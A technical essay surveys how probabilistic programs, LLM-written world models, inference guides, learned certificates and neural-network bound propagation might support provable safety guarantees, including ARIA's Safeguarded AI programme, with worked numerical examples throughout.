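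RefineStat checks each statement as the language model produces it. The statement must parse, use a distribution that exists, give its parameters the right names, types and ranges, and refer only to variables the program has already defined. If a statement fails, the language model rewrites it. RefineStat then runs inference and applies seven diagnostics, most of which check whether the sampler worked properly. It keeps programs that pass at least five and picks the one with the best estimated fit to held-out data. On five datasets, programs that small models wrote with RefineStat often matched or beat those of much larger models.

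The squared sigma would probably pass every check on the statement, because 9 is a valid standard deviation, and the later diagnostics might not catch it. A statistician reading the program would see the error at once, which is a fair argument for readable models. But that argument holds only if a statistician reads the program, and RefineStat doesn't include that step.

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) applies the idea to decision problems in which an agent sees only part of the state. A language model proposes and revises programs for how the state changes, what the agent observes, where it starts and what earns a reward. In small grid worlds and robot tasks, planning with these programs required less experience than tabular learning or behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions.

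Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, stopped asking for probabilities. They found that language models are much better at writing plain deterministic Python, presumably because they have seen far more of it. Their world models for Atari games consist of hundreds of small rules, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Software turns each rule into a distribution that puts most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on the others. It then multiplies the distributions together:

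$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the distribution from rule *i*, and $\theta_i$ is a weight fitted to data. Suppose a character's speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One rule with weight 1 gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with weight 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The combined probabilities are about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

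Each rule is easy to read, but the prediction depends on the weights of all the rules that apply. Some of the resulting programs are more than 4,000 lines long. An auditor could agree with every rule and still not know what the model will predict.

### How the programs compare with learned simulators

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes the trade-off in broad terms. Learned models reproduce their environments faithfully but are hard to verify. Programs can be verified and reused, but someone has to produce one for each environment.

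The strongest argument for programs is that they need little data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave their system under 1,000 frames of demonstration for each game, less than a minute of play, and then let it take at most 3,000 steps of its own. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it averaged −12.3. PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model, scored −21 after 100,000 steps, needed over a million to overtake the programs, and reached 17 after 20 million. On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO never scored, while the programs earned 100 points. They earned 100 again on a rearranged version without a new demonstration.

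These results don't compare programs with neural world models, since PPO isn't one. For that comparison, Piriyakulkij and colleagues point to Diamond, a neural simulator that still showed players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of footage. Their own system relies on an object detector instead of working from pixels, and they had to repair the detector by hand for each game.

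Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *CASSANDRA*. They modelled two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and a theme park, using code for the deterministic parts (such as paying for a new ride) and a causal graph for the random ones (such as how many guests come). A language model drafts the graph from the documentation, and a search then adds and removes links to fit the data. For the theme park, they had 84 recorded runs on seven park layouts and tested on three others. The main baseline was WALL-E, which combines coded rules with a language model that predicts the next state directly.

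| Theme-park result | CASSANDRA | WALL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Error on random quantities (scaled) | 0.248 | 0.515 |
| Error on deterministic numbers (scaled) | 0.176 | 0.084 |
| Accuracy on deterministic categories | 100% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether an action is allowed | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| Time per prediction | 10.7 s | 222.3 s |
| Parks still solvent after 50 days | 95% | 27% |

The readable model does better in most rows but not all. Both systems had about an hour of search per decision, so the survival gap may be partly due to CASSANDRA being twenty times faster. CASSANDRA also isn't fully readable. Its graph shows that customer satisfaction affects the number of customers, a link the coffee-shop documentation left out. The graph also contains a false link between coffee and milk stocks, which an auditor could delete. But a neural network computes each random variable's distribution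 from its causes, so nobody can tell from reading the model how much satisfaction matters.

The coffee shop results also cast doubt on prediction error as a measure of a world model. Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared their graph with a version that predicts each quantity independently. Average errors were statistically the same, yet agents planning with the full graph finished with about 9,950 in the bank, while those using the independent version finished with 4,850 and sometimes went bankrupt. *Agent2World* (2025) reports a similar result on 18 simulated control tasks, where programs with nearly identical next-state accuracy (0.917 and 0.914 on the discrete tasks) differed in how useful they were for planning. The problem is worse for safety proofs, because accidents usually require several things to go wrong together, which an average over single quantities barely reflects.

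Programs can model simple worlds perfectly. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), language models wrote programs that correctly predicted every tested move of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A search algorithm using the Connect Four program beat the same language model playing unaided by 29 games to 1, and all the paper's experiments cost about $2. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), checked programs matched their environments bit for bit, while dynamics in the style of a learned model accumulated errors from step to step. Planning with a model that hallucinated gave worse results than planning without a model.

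In the same experiments, a language model with 7 billion weights that wrote the whole program in one piece failed beyond about eight interacting rules. A power grid has many more. Larger models will presumably handle more rules, and splitting the work into small functions, as PoE-World and CASSANDRA do, is an obvious remedy.

Physical systems are harder to model than board games, even when the program can be short. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) probes an environment to choose the kind of law that governs it, then fits the law's parameters to recorded data. Plans made with the resulting code succeeded 69.0% of the time on average, 23.5 percentage points more than with the best earlier code-based method. These figures compare only code-based methods.

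These papers show that language models can write useful programs from little data, but none reports an expert audit, which separates Level 3 from the levels below. We still do not know how long an expert would need to check a 4,000-line world model, or how many of its errors the expert would find.

### People as sets of allowed behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that readability and accuracy may conflict, especially when modelling people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

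Their answer is to stop predicting people. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier has to prove the specification for every combination. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. If $\Pi$ is the set of combinations, the proof has to show that

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} P_\pi(\text{harm}) \leq u$$

A set of possible pedestrian behaviours can be readable even though pedestrians themselves are opaque. "No pedestrian moves faster than 13 metres per second" is a short claim, and it is far easier to defend than a probability distribution over what pedestrians do.

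If we treat every behaviour in the set as equally likely, the probabilities depend on an arbitrary choice of which quantity to measure. Suppose a pedestrian crosses a 10-metre road at between 1 and 2 metres per second. If all speeds in that range are equally likely, the chance of a speed below 1.5 is one half. The same range of speeds means crossing times between 5 and 10 seconds, and if all those times are equally likely, the chance of a speed below 1.5 is two thirds. An appendix to Dalrymple's thesis makes the general point that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure.

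The guarantee also still holds when behaviour changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, those miles become much weaker evidence of safety. A proof that covers aggressive driving from the start doesn't have this problem.

Allowing a range of pedestrian behaviour in the model, instead of a single rate, weakens the bound that can be proved. Suppose a car's brakes fail once in 1,000 approaches, whatever the pedestrian does, and a collision needs both a brake failure and a person stepping out. If the model assumes that people step out once in 200 approaches, the collision risk is 5 in a million. If it allows any rate up to 1 in 20, the provable bound is 50 in a million. If it allows any behaviour at all, the bound is 1,000 in a million, because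 the verifier must consider a person who always steps out. A specification that tolerates 10 in a million is then provable only with the single figure of 1 in 200, which is precise but may be wrong. Failing to prove it with the wider models doesn't show that the car is dangerous, but an engineer may have to make the car drive very slowly to get a proof.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Dalrymple's example of a specification counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, so accidents that would have happened anyway don't count against the controller. This doesn't help at the crossing, where a collision still counts because the person would have been unharmed had the car stayed parked. The modeller can also shrink the set of allowed behaviours, but each one left out adds an assumption about people that the proof doesn't check.

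Nondeterminism is also awkward to add to a probabilistic programming language, because `sample` needs a distribution and a nondeterministic choice doesn't have one. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and then lets an unpredictable person pick heads or tails. In the worst case, the person always matches the coin. If the person picks first, the chance of a match is exactly one half. The two lines look independent, but they can't safely be swapped as they could if both were ordinary random draws. Researchers at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, listed this as an open problem.

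A broader objection is that the world is too complicated for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last argument suggests that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI, but gives no reason to think that people could read it.

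### The Safeguarded AI programme from 2024 to 2026

ARIA's programme was the largest test of whether this view could be put into practice, and its plans have changed a good deal. The 2024 thesis had three parts: a modelling language with a proof checker, a machine-learning effort, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. The machine-learning effort was to adapt frontier AI systems to help experts write world models at Levels 2 to 4, a range that excluded black-box simulators. Dalrymple also avoided the hardest cases by preferring applications that scientists already broadly understand and that small disturbances don't make unpredictable.

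In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that most of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team. He broadened the toolkit to cover software and hardware, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

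Ammann, by then programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million meant for machine learning had gone to the tools. She thought timely international agreement on the gatekeeper idea had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity suits the demand for readable models because engineers designed the software and hardware and can often say exactly how they should behave.

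Ammann suggests that in climate, ecology and macroeconomics, where causes are uncertain, verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A consistent model doesn't contradict itself or the evidence, but it can still be wrong about the world, so this would guarantee less than a proof of safety.

Humans remain the auditors in the new plan. Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs in bulk, so that people will need to trust only the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. She wants tools that help a small team find hidden assumptions and edge cases in both. She also lists as an open question how far the programme can count on frontier models to stay reliable and steerable, for instance through 2030. The answer matters more if the same kind of model helps both to write the world model and to audit it.

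Both versions of the thesis require the modelling language to express neural networks, because the controller under test may be one. Ammann calls this "less a semantic challenge than a practical one", since a network is a continuous function and the language already handles those. The difficulty is storing and computing with something so large. Dalrymple had written much the same in 2024 and suggested building on the ONNX format, so Ammann's wording is not a softening of the position.

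He had also listed language models and diffusion models, the technology behind most image generators, among the kinds of model the language should be able to describe. A programmer could therefore include a trained simulator in the world model, and the simulator would have a precise mathematical meaning. The only obstacle is the requirement that people audit the model.

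## The view that networks should only propose answers

Inference in a model that people can read may still be too slow, because the posterior has no formula. A neural network can help without making the model less readable if it stays in the guide, where it proposes values for the latent variables. A separate calculation with the model then corrects these proposals.

A guide does not change the model's distribution, even if its network is badly trained, so how much it can distort an answer depends on how good the correction is.

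### How the correction works

The simplest correction is importance sampling. Suppose a blurred handwritten digit is either a 1 or a 7, and the model gives each a prior probability of one half. The image has probability 0.02 under the model if the digit is a 1 and 0.08 if it is a 7, so the posterior probability of a 7 is 0.8. A badly trained guide looks at the image and draws "1" 90% of the time. Importance sampling gives each draw *z* a weight, which is the model's probability for the draw and the image *x* together, divided by the guide's probability for the draw:

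$$w(z) = \frac{p(x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

A "1" gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.9, or about 0.011, and a "7" gets 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.1, or 0.4. A sample of 1,000 draws will contain about 900 ones, with a total weight of 10, and about 100 sevens, with a total weight of 40. The sevens have 40/50 of the weight, which is the correct 0.8. A better guide would need fewer draws for the same accuracy, but the estimate would converge to the same number.

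Plain variational inference has no such step. Training adjusts the guide, and the trained guide's distribution is the answer. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a small Pyro program in *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs*. A latent number *v* has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 if *v* is positive and −2 otherwise. The observed measurement is 0. The guide is a normal distribution with its standard deviation fixed at 1, so training can change only its mean.

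The best mean is about 2.0. A user relying on the trained guide would conclude that *v* exceeds 5 with a probability of about 0.14%. The true posterior probability is 26%, because the measurement provides evidence only about the likely sign of *v* and leaves its size as uncertain as before. Training would finish without a warning, since the software can't compute how far the evidence lower bound is from the quantity it bounds. A more flexible guide would reduce the error, but nothing would correct what remained.

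Importance sampling works poorly for programs with many steps because the weights multiply. Suppose the weight at each step is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. After 100 steps the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is $1.25^{100}$, or about 5 billion. As a rule of thumb, when the average weight is 1, dividing the number of weighted draws by the average squared weight gives the equivalent number of draws from the posterior. A billion of these weighted draws would therefore be equivalent to less than one draw from the posterior.

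Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by running many copies of the program, called particles, side by side. After each observation it weights the particles and resamples them, which duplicates those with high weights, drops most of those with low weights, and resets the weights to be equal. A neural guide can use the next observation to propose each particle's next state, and the weight then corrects for the difference between the guide and the model.

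Boreale and Collodi (2026), in *Parallelizable Feynman–Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, prove that a basic form of the method, the particle filter, converges to the exact meaning of the program as the number of particles grows. Their particles follow the program itself, without a guide. Loops that may run forever were the hard part, since a simulation has to stop somewhere. They prove that averages over traces cut off at a fixed length bound the answer for the full program. The particle filter's estimates of those averages are exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

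The correction also works only if the software computes the weights correctly, and the bug that Zaiser and colleagues found in Gen was an error in this calculation.

### Guides that miss part of the posterior

Suppose the guide for the blurred digit never draws a "7". All 1,000 draws are "1" and have the same weight, so importance sampling gives "1" a probability of 100%. Equal weights normally indicate a perfect guide, so the usual diagnostics would not detect the problem.

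Absolute continuity rules this out. It requires that any set of traces with positive probability under the posterior also have positive probability under the guide. Variational inference requires the reverse condition, because its objective contains the logarithm of the model's density at the points the guide draws. If the guide draws a value the model makes impossible, that logarithm is minus infinity.

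*Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) illustrates both conditions with a small model that draws a positive number *x* from a gamma distribution. If *x* is below 2, the model goes straight to a measurement. Otherwise it first draws another latent variable, *y*, between 0 and 1.

A faulty guide for variational inference draws *x* from a normal distribution, which sometimes produces negative numbers. The same guide would be valid for importance sampling, where negative draws would get a weight of zero and only waste time. A faulty guide for importance sampling draws *x* from a Poisson distribution, which produces only whole numbers, while the posterior has all its probability on the values in between. It also fails to draw *y* when *x* is above 10.

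Wang and colleagues designed a language whose type checker rejects both guides before they run. The model and the guide are coroutines, meaning programs that take turns and exchange messages. When the model reaches a latent variable, the guide draws a value and sends it over. When the model reaches a branch that affects which variables come next, it sends back the branch it took. A guide type describes the sequence of messages that the two programs may exchange. For this model the type is

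$$\mathbb{R}_+ \wedge \big(\mathbf{1} \;\&\; (\mathbb{R}_{(0,1)} \wedge \mathbf{1})\big)$$

This means a positive real number, followed by a choice of branch. One branch ends there (the symbol **1** marks an end), and the other continues with a number between 0 and 1 before ending. The checker infers the type from the code, so programmers don't have to write it. For the normal guide, it infers a type that begins with $\mathbb{R}$ (any real number), but the model's type begins with $\mathbb{R}_+$, so the checker rejects the pair. It also rejects the Poisson guide, whose type begins with the natural numbers.

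Wang and colleagues prove that if the model and the guide have the same type, the posterior and the guide are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. This is more than importance sampling needs, so the checker also rejects the normal guide, which is valid but wasteful.

The theorem is especially useful for neural guides because the type depends on the family of distributions, not on the numbers the network supplies. An encoder that returns a mean and a positive spread for a normal distribution has the type $\mathbb{R}$ whatever its weights are. The guarantee therefore holds even for uninterpretable or untrained networks. One of the 29 test programs was a variational autoencoder, and inferring its types and generating its code took about 10 milliseconds. The checker handled 25 of the 29 programs, compared with 18 for an earlier type system.

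The main restriction is that the guide must draw its variables in the same order as the model. Amortized inference sometimes works better with a different order, which the earlier type system allowed.

A matching guide can also be hard to write when the set of latent variables changes from run to run. *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reports that even experts struggle with this. Its method splits the program into sub-programs, each with a fixed set of variables, and automatically builds a guide for each.

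### Errors in Pyro's own examples

To test how often these mismatches occur in real code, Lee and colleagues wrote an analyser that checks, without running the code, whether a Pyro model and its guide have matching supports (a distribution's support is the set of values it can produce). They applied it to eight example programs from Pyro's website. Six passed, including an image model with about six million trainable parameters, which took four seconds to check. The number of parameters matters little because the analyser tracks array shapes and distribution families, not the parameters' values.

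One of the other two had a bug that nobody had reported. It was a Bayesian regression, which fits a line to points with an unknown noise level, sigma. The model drew sigma uniformly between 0 and 10, and the guide drew it from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05. The guide's mean started at 1, which is 20 standard deviations above zero, so sigma would practically never be negative. But training moves the mean, and if it reached 0.1, about one draw in 44 would be negative.

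The remaining program, a model of topics in documents, failed the check because its guide put all the probability on a single point, while the model had a continuous distribution. The program correctly implemented a different algorithm, variational expectation-maximisation, and used Pyro's inference engine for the optimisation step.

The analyser also ran on 39 cases from Pyro's test suite. It crashed on eight, mostly because it didn't support one way of looping over subsampled data. In two of the other 31, Pyro's repository labelled the pair invalid, but the analyser correctly disagreed.

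Matching the supports doesn't always fix the problem. Lee and colleagues tried two repairs to the regression, giving sigma a normal distribution in both programs or a uniform distribution in both. The supports then agree, but the objective is still infinite because both guides can draw a sigma arbitrarily close to zero. As sigma approaches zero, the log probability of the data falls like $-1/\sigma^2$, and the average of $1/\sigma^2$ over a range that reaches zero is infinite.

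Training can fail even when the objective is finite. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the guide for *v* is uniform between $\theta - 1$ and $\theta + 1$. The score estimator, a standard way of estimating the gradient, uses the derivative of the guide's log density with respect to $\theta$. A uniform density is flat, so that derivative is zero at every draw, and $\theta$ stays at its starting value of 3, although the best value is 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their types don't cover conditions like this, so their guarantee for variational inference is only partial.

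### A valid guide that still fails

Importance sampling has fewer conditions to meet, but meeting them doesn't make it accurate. Take a posterior that is standard normal, with density *p*, and a guide *q* that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Both cover the whole number line, so absolute continuity holds for every positive *s*. The accuracy depends on the average squared weight:

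$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = \int \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int e^{-x^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{2s^2}\right)}\,dx$$

The integral is finite only if the bracket is positive, which requires $s^2 > 1/2$. Otherwise, the weights have infinite variance. When the integral is finite, it equals $s^2/\sqrt{2s^2 - 1}$. With $s = 1$, the guide is perfect and the average is 1.

A guide with *s* = 0.6 has the right shape and centre and is only 40% too narrow, but it can badly misestimate the risk of a rare event. Suppose the dangerous event is that *x* lies more than 3 from zero, which has a true probability of 0.27%. For this guide, 3 is five standard deviations out, so the chance of a draw beyond it is about 6 in 10 million. A run of 10,000 draws contains no such draw 99.4% of the time, and the estimated risk is then exactly zero. In the other runs, a single draw beyond 3 has a weight of at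 least about 1,790, which raises the estimated risk to 15% or more. The estimates do converge eventually, but the usual error bars are invalid because they assume a finite variance, and the variance here is infinite.

The guide in the example with the latent number *v* is much worse. Its standard deviation is only a fifth of the prior's. Weighting its draws would be valid in principle, but 3.7% of the posterior lies above 10, and the guide produces a value that large less than once in a quadrillion draws. Variational inference tends to produce guides that are too narrow to be good proposals, because its objective penalises a guide heavily for drawing values that are improbable under the model and only lightly for missing probable ones.

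Guides that are too wide are safer. With *s* = 2 the average squared weight is 1.51, so 10,000 draws give an effective sample size of about 6,600. But this loss also multiplies across variables. With twenty independent latent variables, as in the autoencoder from the Pyro paper, using the same guide for each variable reduces the effective sample size to less than three.

One remedy is to draw a tenth of the values from the prior and the rest from the guide, and to divide by the density of this mixture when computing the weights. No weight can then exceed ten times the largest value of the likelihood. Bounded weights have a finite variance, and standard inequalities limit the error after any given number of independent draws. This is close to the finite-time guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues ask of a verifier, and it holds however bad the network is. But when the data are informative,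 the largest likelihood is far bigger than the average one, so the guarantee requires many more draws and may take almost as much computation as working without the network.

### When nobody can compute the weights

In many sciences the correction isn't available, because a weight contains the likelihood and a simulator usually provides no way to calculate it. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) gives the example of simulations that start from random ripples in the early universe and compute a map of today's galaxies. Anyone can run the simulator forwards, but the probability of one particular map is an integral over every possible starting pattern, and that integral has millions of dimensions.

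Neural posterior estimation gets around this by training on simulations. The software draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator on each set, and trains a network to give a high probability to the parameters that produced each result. For a new observation, the trained network returns an approximate posterior almost immediately. This amortized inference is most useful when observations arrive often, as with gravitational-wave detectors, which now record a new event every few days. But the network's output is the final answer, as in variational inference. Researchers can instead train a network to approximate the likelihood and then run Markov chain Monte Carlo on it, but this puts the network in the model, which the proposal-only view is meant to avoid.

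Without a correction, people have to test the network, and the standard test measures expected coverage. A researcher simulates many cases with known parameters, uses the network to compute a region for each one that should contain the true parameters with 90% probability, and counts how often it does. If the regions contain the true parameters in only 70% of cases, the network is overconfident.

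In 2022, Hermans and colleagues asked whether simulation-based inference faced a "trust crisis" and found that common algorithms could produce overconfident posteriors, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) recounts. One cause is that many different networks fit the same training simulations equally well but disagree on new data, and a single trained network does not reflect that disagreement. Later researchers tried several remedies, including conformal prediction, which widens the credible regions until they contain the true parameters often enough on held-out simulations.

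Overconfidence is still a problem when simulations take a lot of computation. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, report that networks trained on few simulations are often overconfident. They train the network against the worst case among all data distributions within a certain distance of the simulated one, which makes it less likely to fit chance features of a small sample. This consistently improved coverage on standard benchmark tasks. With enough simulations, the results can be good. Amerio reports well-calibrated coverage in every configuration he tested, and on most tasks a classifier distinguished the network's samples from reference samples with only 50% to 56% accuracy, where 50% is guessing.

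Good coverage is still weak evidence for a safety argument, because it is an average over the prior. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass the test. A network would also pass if its 90% regions contained the true value for 90.5% of ordinary observations but only 40% of a hazardous kind that makes up 1% of cases. The test uses simulated data, so it also can't reveal an error in the simulator.

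### Certificates that a solver can check

A learned certificate also keeps the network out of the model, but it allows a much stronger check. One kind, the non-negative repulsing supermartingale, bounds the probability that a program ever reaches a bad state. It is a function *V* that assigns every program state a non-negative number, which is at least 1 in every bad state. From any other state, the expected value of *V* after one step is no higher than its current value. The value of *V* at the start is then an upper bound on that probability.

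For example, a program starts with *x* = 0 and, at each step, adds 1 with probability 1/3 or subtracts 1 with probability 2/3. The bad states are those with *x* at 10 or more. The function $V(x) = 2^{x-10}$ is a valid certificate, because its expected value after one step is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2V(x) + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}V(x) = V(x)$$

*V* starts at 1/1024, and its average over all runs can't rise above that. *V* is never negative, and it is at least 1 when a run reaches 10, so the program reaches 10 with a probability of at most 1/1024.

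For more complicated programs, somebody has to find *V*. Older methods search symbolically and assume that *V* is linear or polynomial. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use a neural network as *V* instead. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Train the network on a sample of program states, so that it satisfies the conditions there and gives as low a value as possible at the start.
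2. Ask a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether a set of formulas about numbers has a solution, to find any state at all that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add that state to the sample and train again. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds.

Suppose the network in the example returned the correct values everywhere except at *x* = 5, where it returned 0.03. The expected value one step later is 0.03125, which is higher, so the solver would return *x* = 5 as a counterexample. Training might have missed that state, but the solver considers every state. A poor network can lead to a loose bound or no bound, but never a false one, as long as the solver is correct and the formulas describe the program accurately.

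Abate and colleagues compare two ways of training. The first estimates the expected value from sampled steps and needs no knowledge of the program's code. It matched the symbolic method's bounds in over half of the existing benchmarks. The second builds the program's formulas into the training objective, and its bounds were tighter than the symbolic ones or comparable to them in every case. Both also found bounds for programs that the symbolic methods can't handle.

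ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funded part of this work, and certificates are prominent in its current plan. Ammann argues that a closed-form proof may be out of reach for a neural network that controls a power grid, but that training a certificate is feasible and checking it takes far less computation than finding it. AI searches for the certificate, and people need to trust only a small checker. She wants the programme's tools to store certificates with their world models and to use failed checks to guide the next search. Barrier functions, which separate safe from unsafe states of a physical system, are certificates of this kind.

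A solver can check a certificate in full because the conditions concern one state and one step at a time. A guide, however, is accurate only if it is close to the whole posterior, and checking this involves the integral that made the guide necessary. For small programs, GuBPI can bound the integral and expose some wrong answers. Proving that the weights never exceed some limit would also help, and that condition again concerns one trace at a time. But each new observation would need its own proof, which would limit only the random error of the estimate.

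Certificates of this kind apply to a narrower range of problems. The programs that Abate and colleagues consider can draw random values, branch and loop forever, but they can't condition on data. A certificate can therefore bound the chance that a program violates an assertion when it runs forwards, but not a probability conditioned on data, such as the probability that the digit in a blurred image is a 7.

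## The view that networks can stay if their outputs are bounded

Keeping every network in the guide requires a readable model, which nobody can write for images of handwritten digits. Some researchers accept a network in the likelihood if people can prove bounds on its output and carry them through the rest of the program.

Limits on a network's output resemble the sets of allowed behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for pedestrians. A proof can treat the network as a component that may return anything within the limits, so nobody has to understand its weights. These limits are proved from the network's known weights, whereas a pedestrian's maximum walking speed is assumed.

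### From intervals to lines

Bound propagation computes certified limits on a network's output by passing limits on its input through each layer. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. If *z* lies in [−1, 1] in the two-neuron program from earlier, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, then ReLU(*z* + 1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(*z*) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these ranges gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2], as the bounds on *y*, although its true range is [0, 1].

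The slack comes from the subtraction. ReLU(*z* + 1) reaches 2 only when *z* is 1, and ReLU(*z*) is then 1 as well, but the intervals keep no record that both terms depend on the same *z*. Smaller boxes reduce the slack. On the box [1, 1.5] the two terms lie in [2, 2.5] and [1, 1.5], so their difference lies in [0.5, 1.5], and every other box of width 0.5 above zero gives the same result. One box for [−3, 0] and six boxes of width 0.5 for [0, 3] therefore prove that *y* is at most 1.5 whenever *z* is between −3 and 3. It follows that

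$$P(y > 1.5) \;\leq\; P(|z| > 3) \;\approx\; 0.0027$$

The true probability is 0. Ten thousand random runs gave an upper bound of 0.0003 at 95% confidence, which is tighter than the bound from seven boxes, although the bound from the boxes is certain. The box below zero can extend to minus infinity, because ReLU(*z*) is 0 there and ReLU(*z* + 1) is at most 1. Ten more boxes of width 0.5 cover the range from 0 to 5. These eleven boxes give a bound of about 0.0000003, which meets a specification of one in a million. Sampling would need about ten million runs to match this at 95% confidence. But intervals can never prove a bound of exactly zero here, because both terms are unbounded on any box that extends to plus infinity, so interval arithmetic can't bound their difference.

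Linear relaxation does better because it keeps track of *z*. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and combines the lines before substituting the range of *z*. Where a ReLU's input has the same sign across the whole box, the ReLU is a straight line. On [0, 3], for example, ReLU(*z* + 1) equals *z* + 1 and ReLU(*z*) equals *z*, so *z* cancels in their difference and *y* is exactly 1. One box therefore replaces six. The same algebra holds for all *z* above zero, so two boxes prove that the probability is exactly 0.

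A ReLU whose input *x* can have either sign needs an approximation. If *x* runs from *l*, below zero, to *u*, above zero, the lines are

$$\alpha x \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\leq\; \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1. On [−1, 1] the first neuron's input is never negative, so only ReLU(*z*) needs the lines. The upper limit on *y* is then *z* + 1 − α*z*. With α = 0 this limit can reach 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it is 1, the true maximum. Versions of CROWN that search for the best slope can therefore prove bounds that versions with a fixed slope miss.

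On [−3, 3], however, no slope α can show that *y* stays below 1.5. Both neurons can have inputs of either sign, and the limit on *y* is 2 + (2/3 − α)*z*. The best choice, α = 2/3, gives a limit of 2. Cutting the box at zero settles the question for both halves.

### Branch and bound

Alternating between bounds and cuts in this way is called branch and bound. The software bounds the whole problem and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It can split the range of an input, as with the boxes, or the sign of a neuron's input. Splitting by sign divides the two-neuron program into the three cases of the hand calculation: *z* below −1, *z* between −1 and 0, and *z* above 0. Once every sign is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function on that region and its bounds are exact. The procedure therefore always finishes in principle, but a network with *K* undecided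 neurons can have up to $2^K$ combinations of signs.

Nobody expects a method that avoids this explosion on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve every problem in a large class that computer scientists believe has no fast method. One of these problems is deciding whether a logical formula can be true. A small construction shows the connection:

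1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable in the formula, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false.
2. Turn each clause into a neuron. For "*a* or *b* or not *c*", the expression 1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails.
3. Add up the *m* clauses.
4. For each input *a*, subtract *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1), which is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

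The output can reach *m* only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below *m* could therefore decide whether any given formula can be true. Computing exact probabilities is harder still. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) points out that, for uniformly distributed inputs, it is as hard as counting all the solutions of such a formula. The paper adds that hardness results concern the worst cases, so they do not determine which problems are solvable in practice.

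Much current work tries to reach a verdict in fewer steps. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, noticed that bounds nearly always improve as the software fixes more signs. The usual procedure fixes one sign, recomputes the bounds, and repeats until the proof succeeds. Their method fixes several at once, then uses binary search to find the earliest point at which the proof works. On 500 image-classification problems, this cut the average time by 17% to 30%. That saving is useful but soon outweighed, because each extra undecided neuron can double the work.

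### Adding up the probability

Random inputs also require adding up the probability of the settled pieces. Li and colleagues' box-cutting procedure does this, and Boetius and colleagues had already implemented the same scheme in a tool called PV. PV works on many boxes in each round. If a box extends to infinity, PV cuts it at 1, then at 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remaining tail has too little probability to matter.

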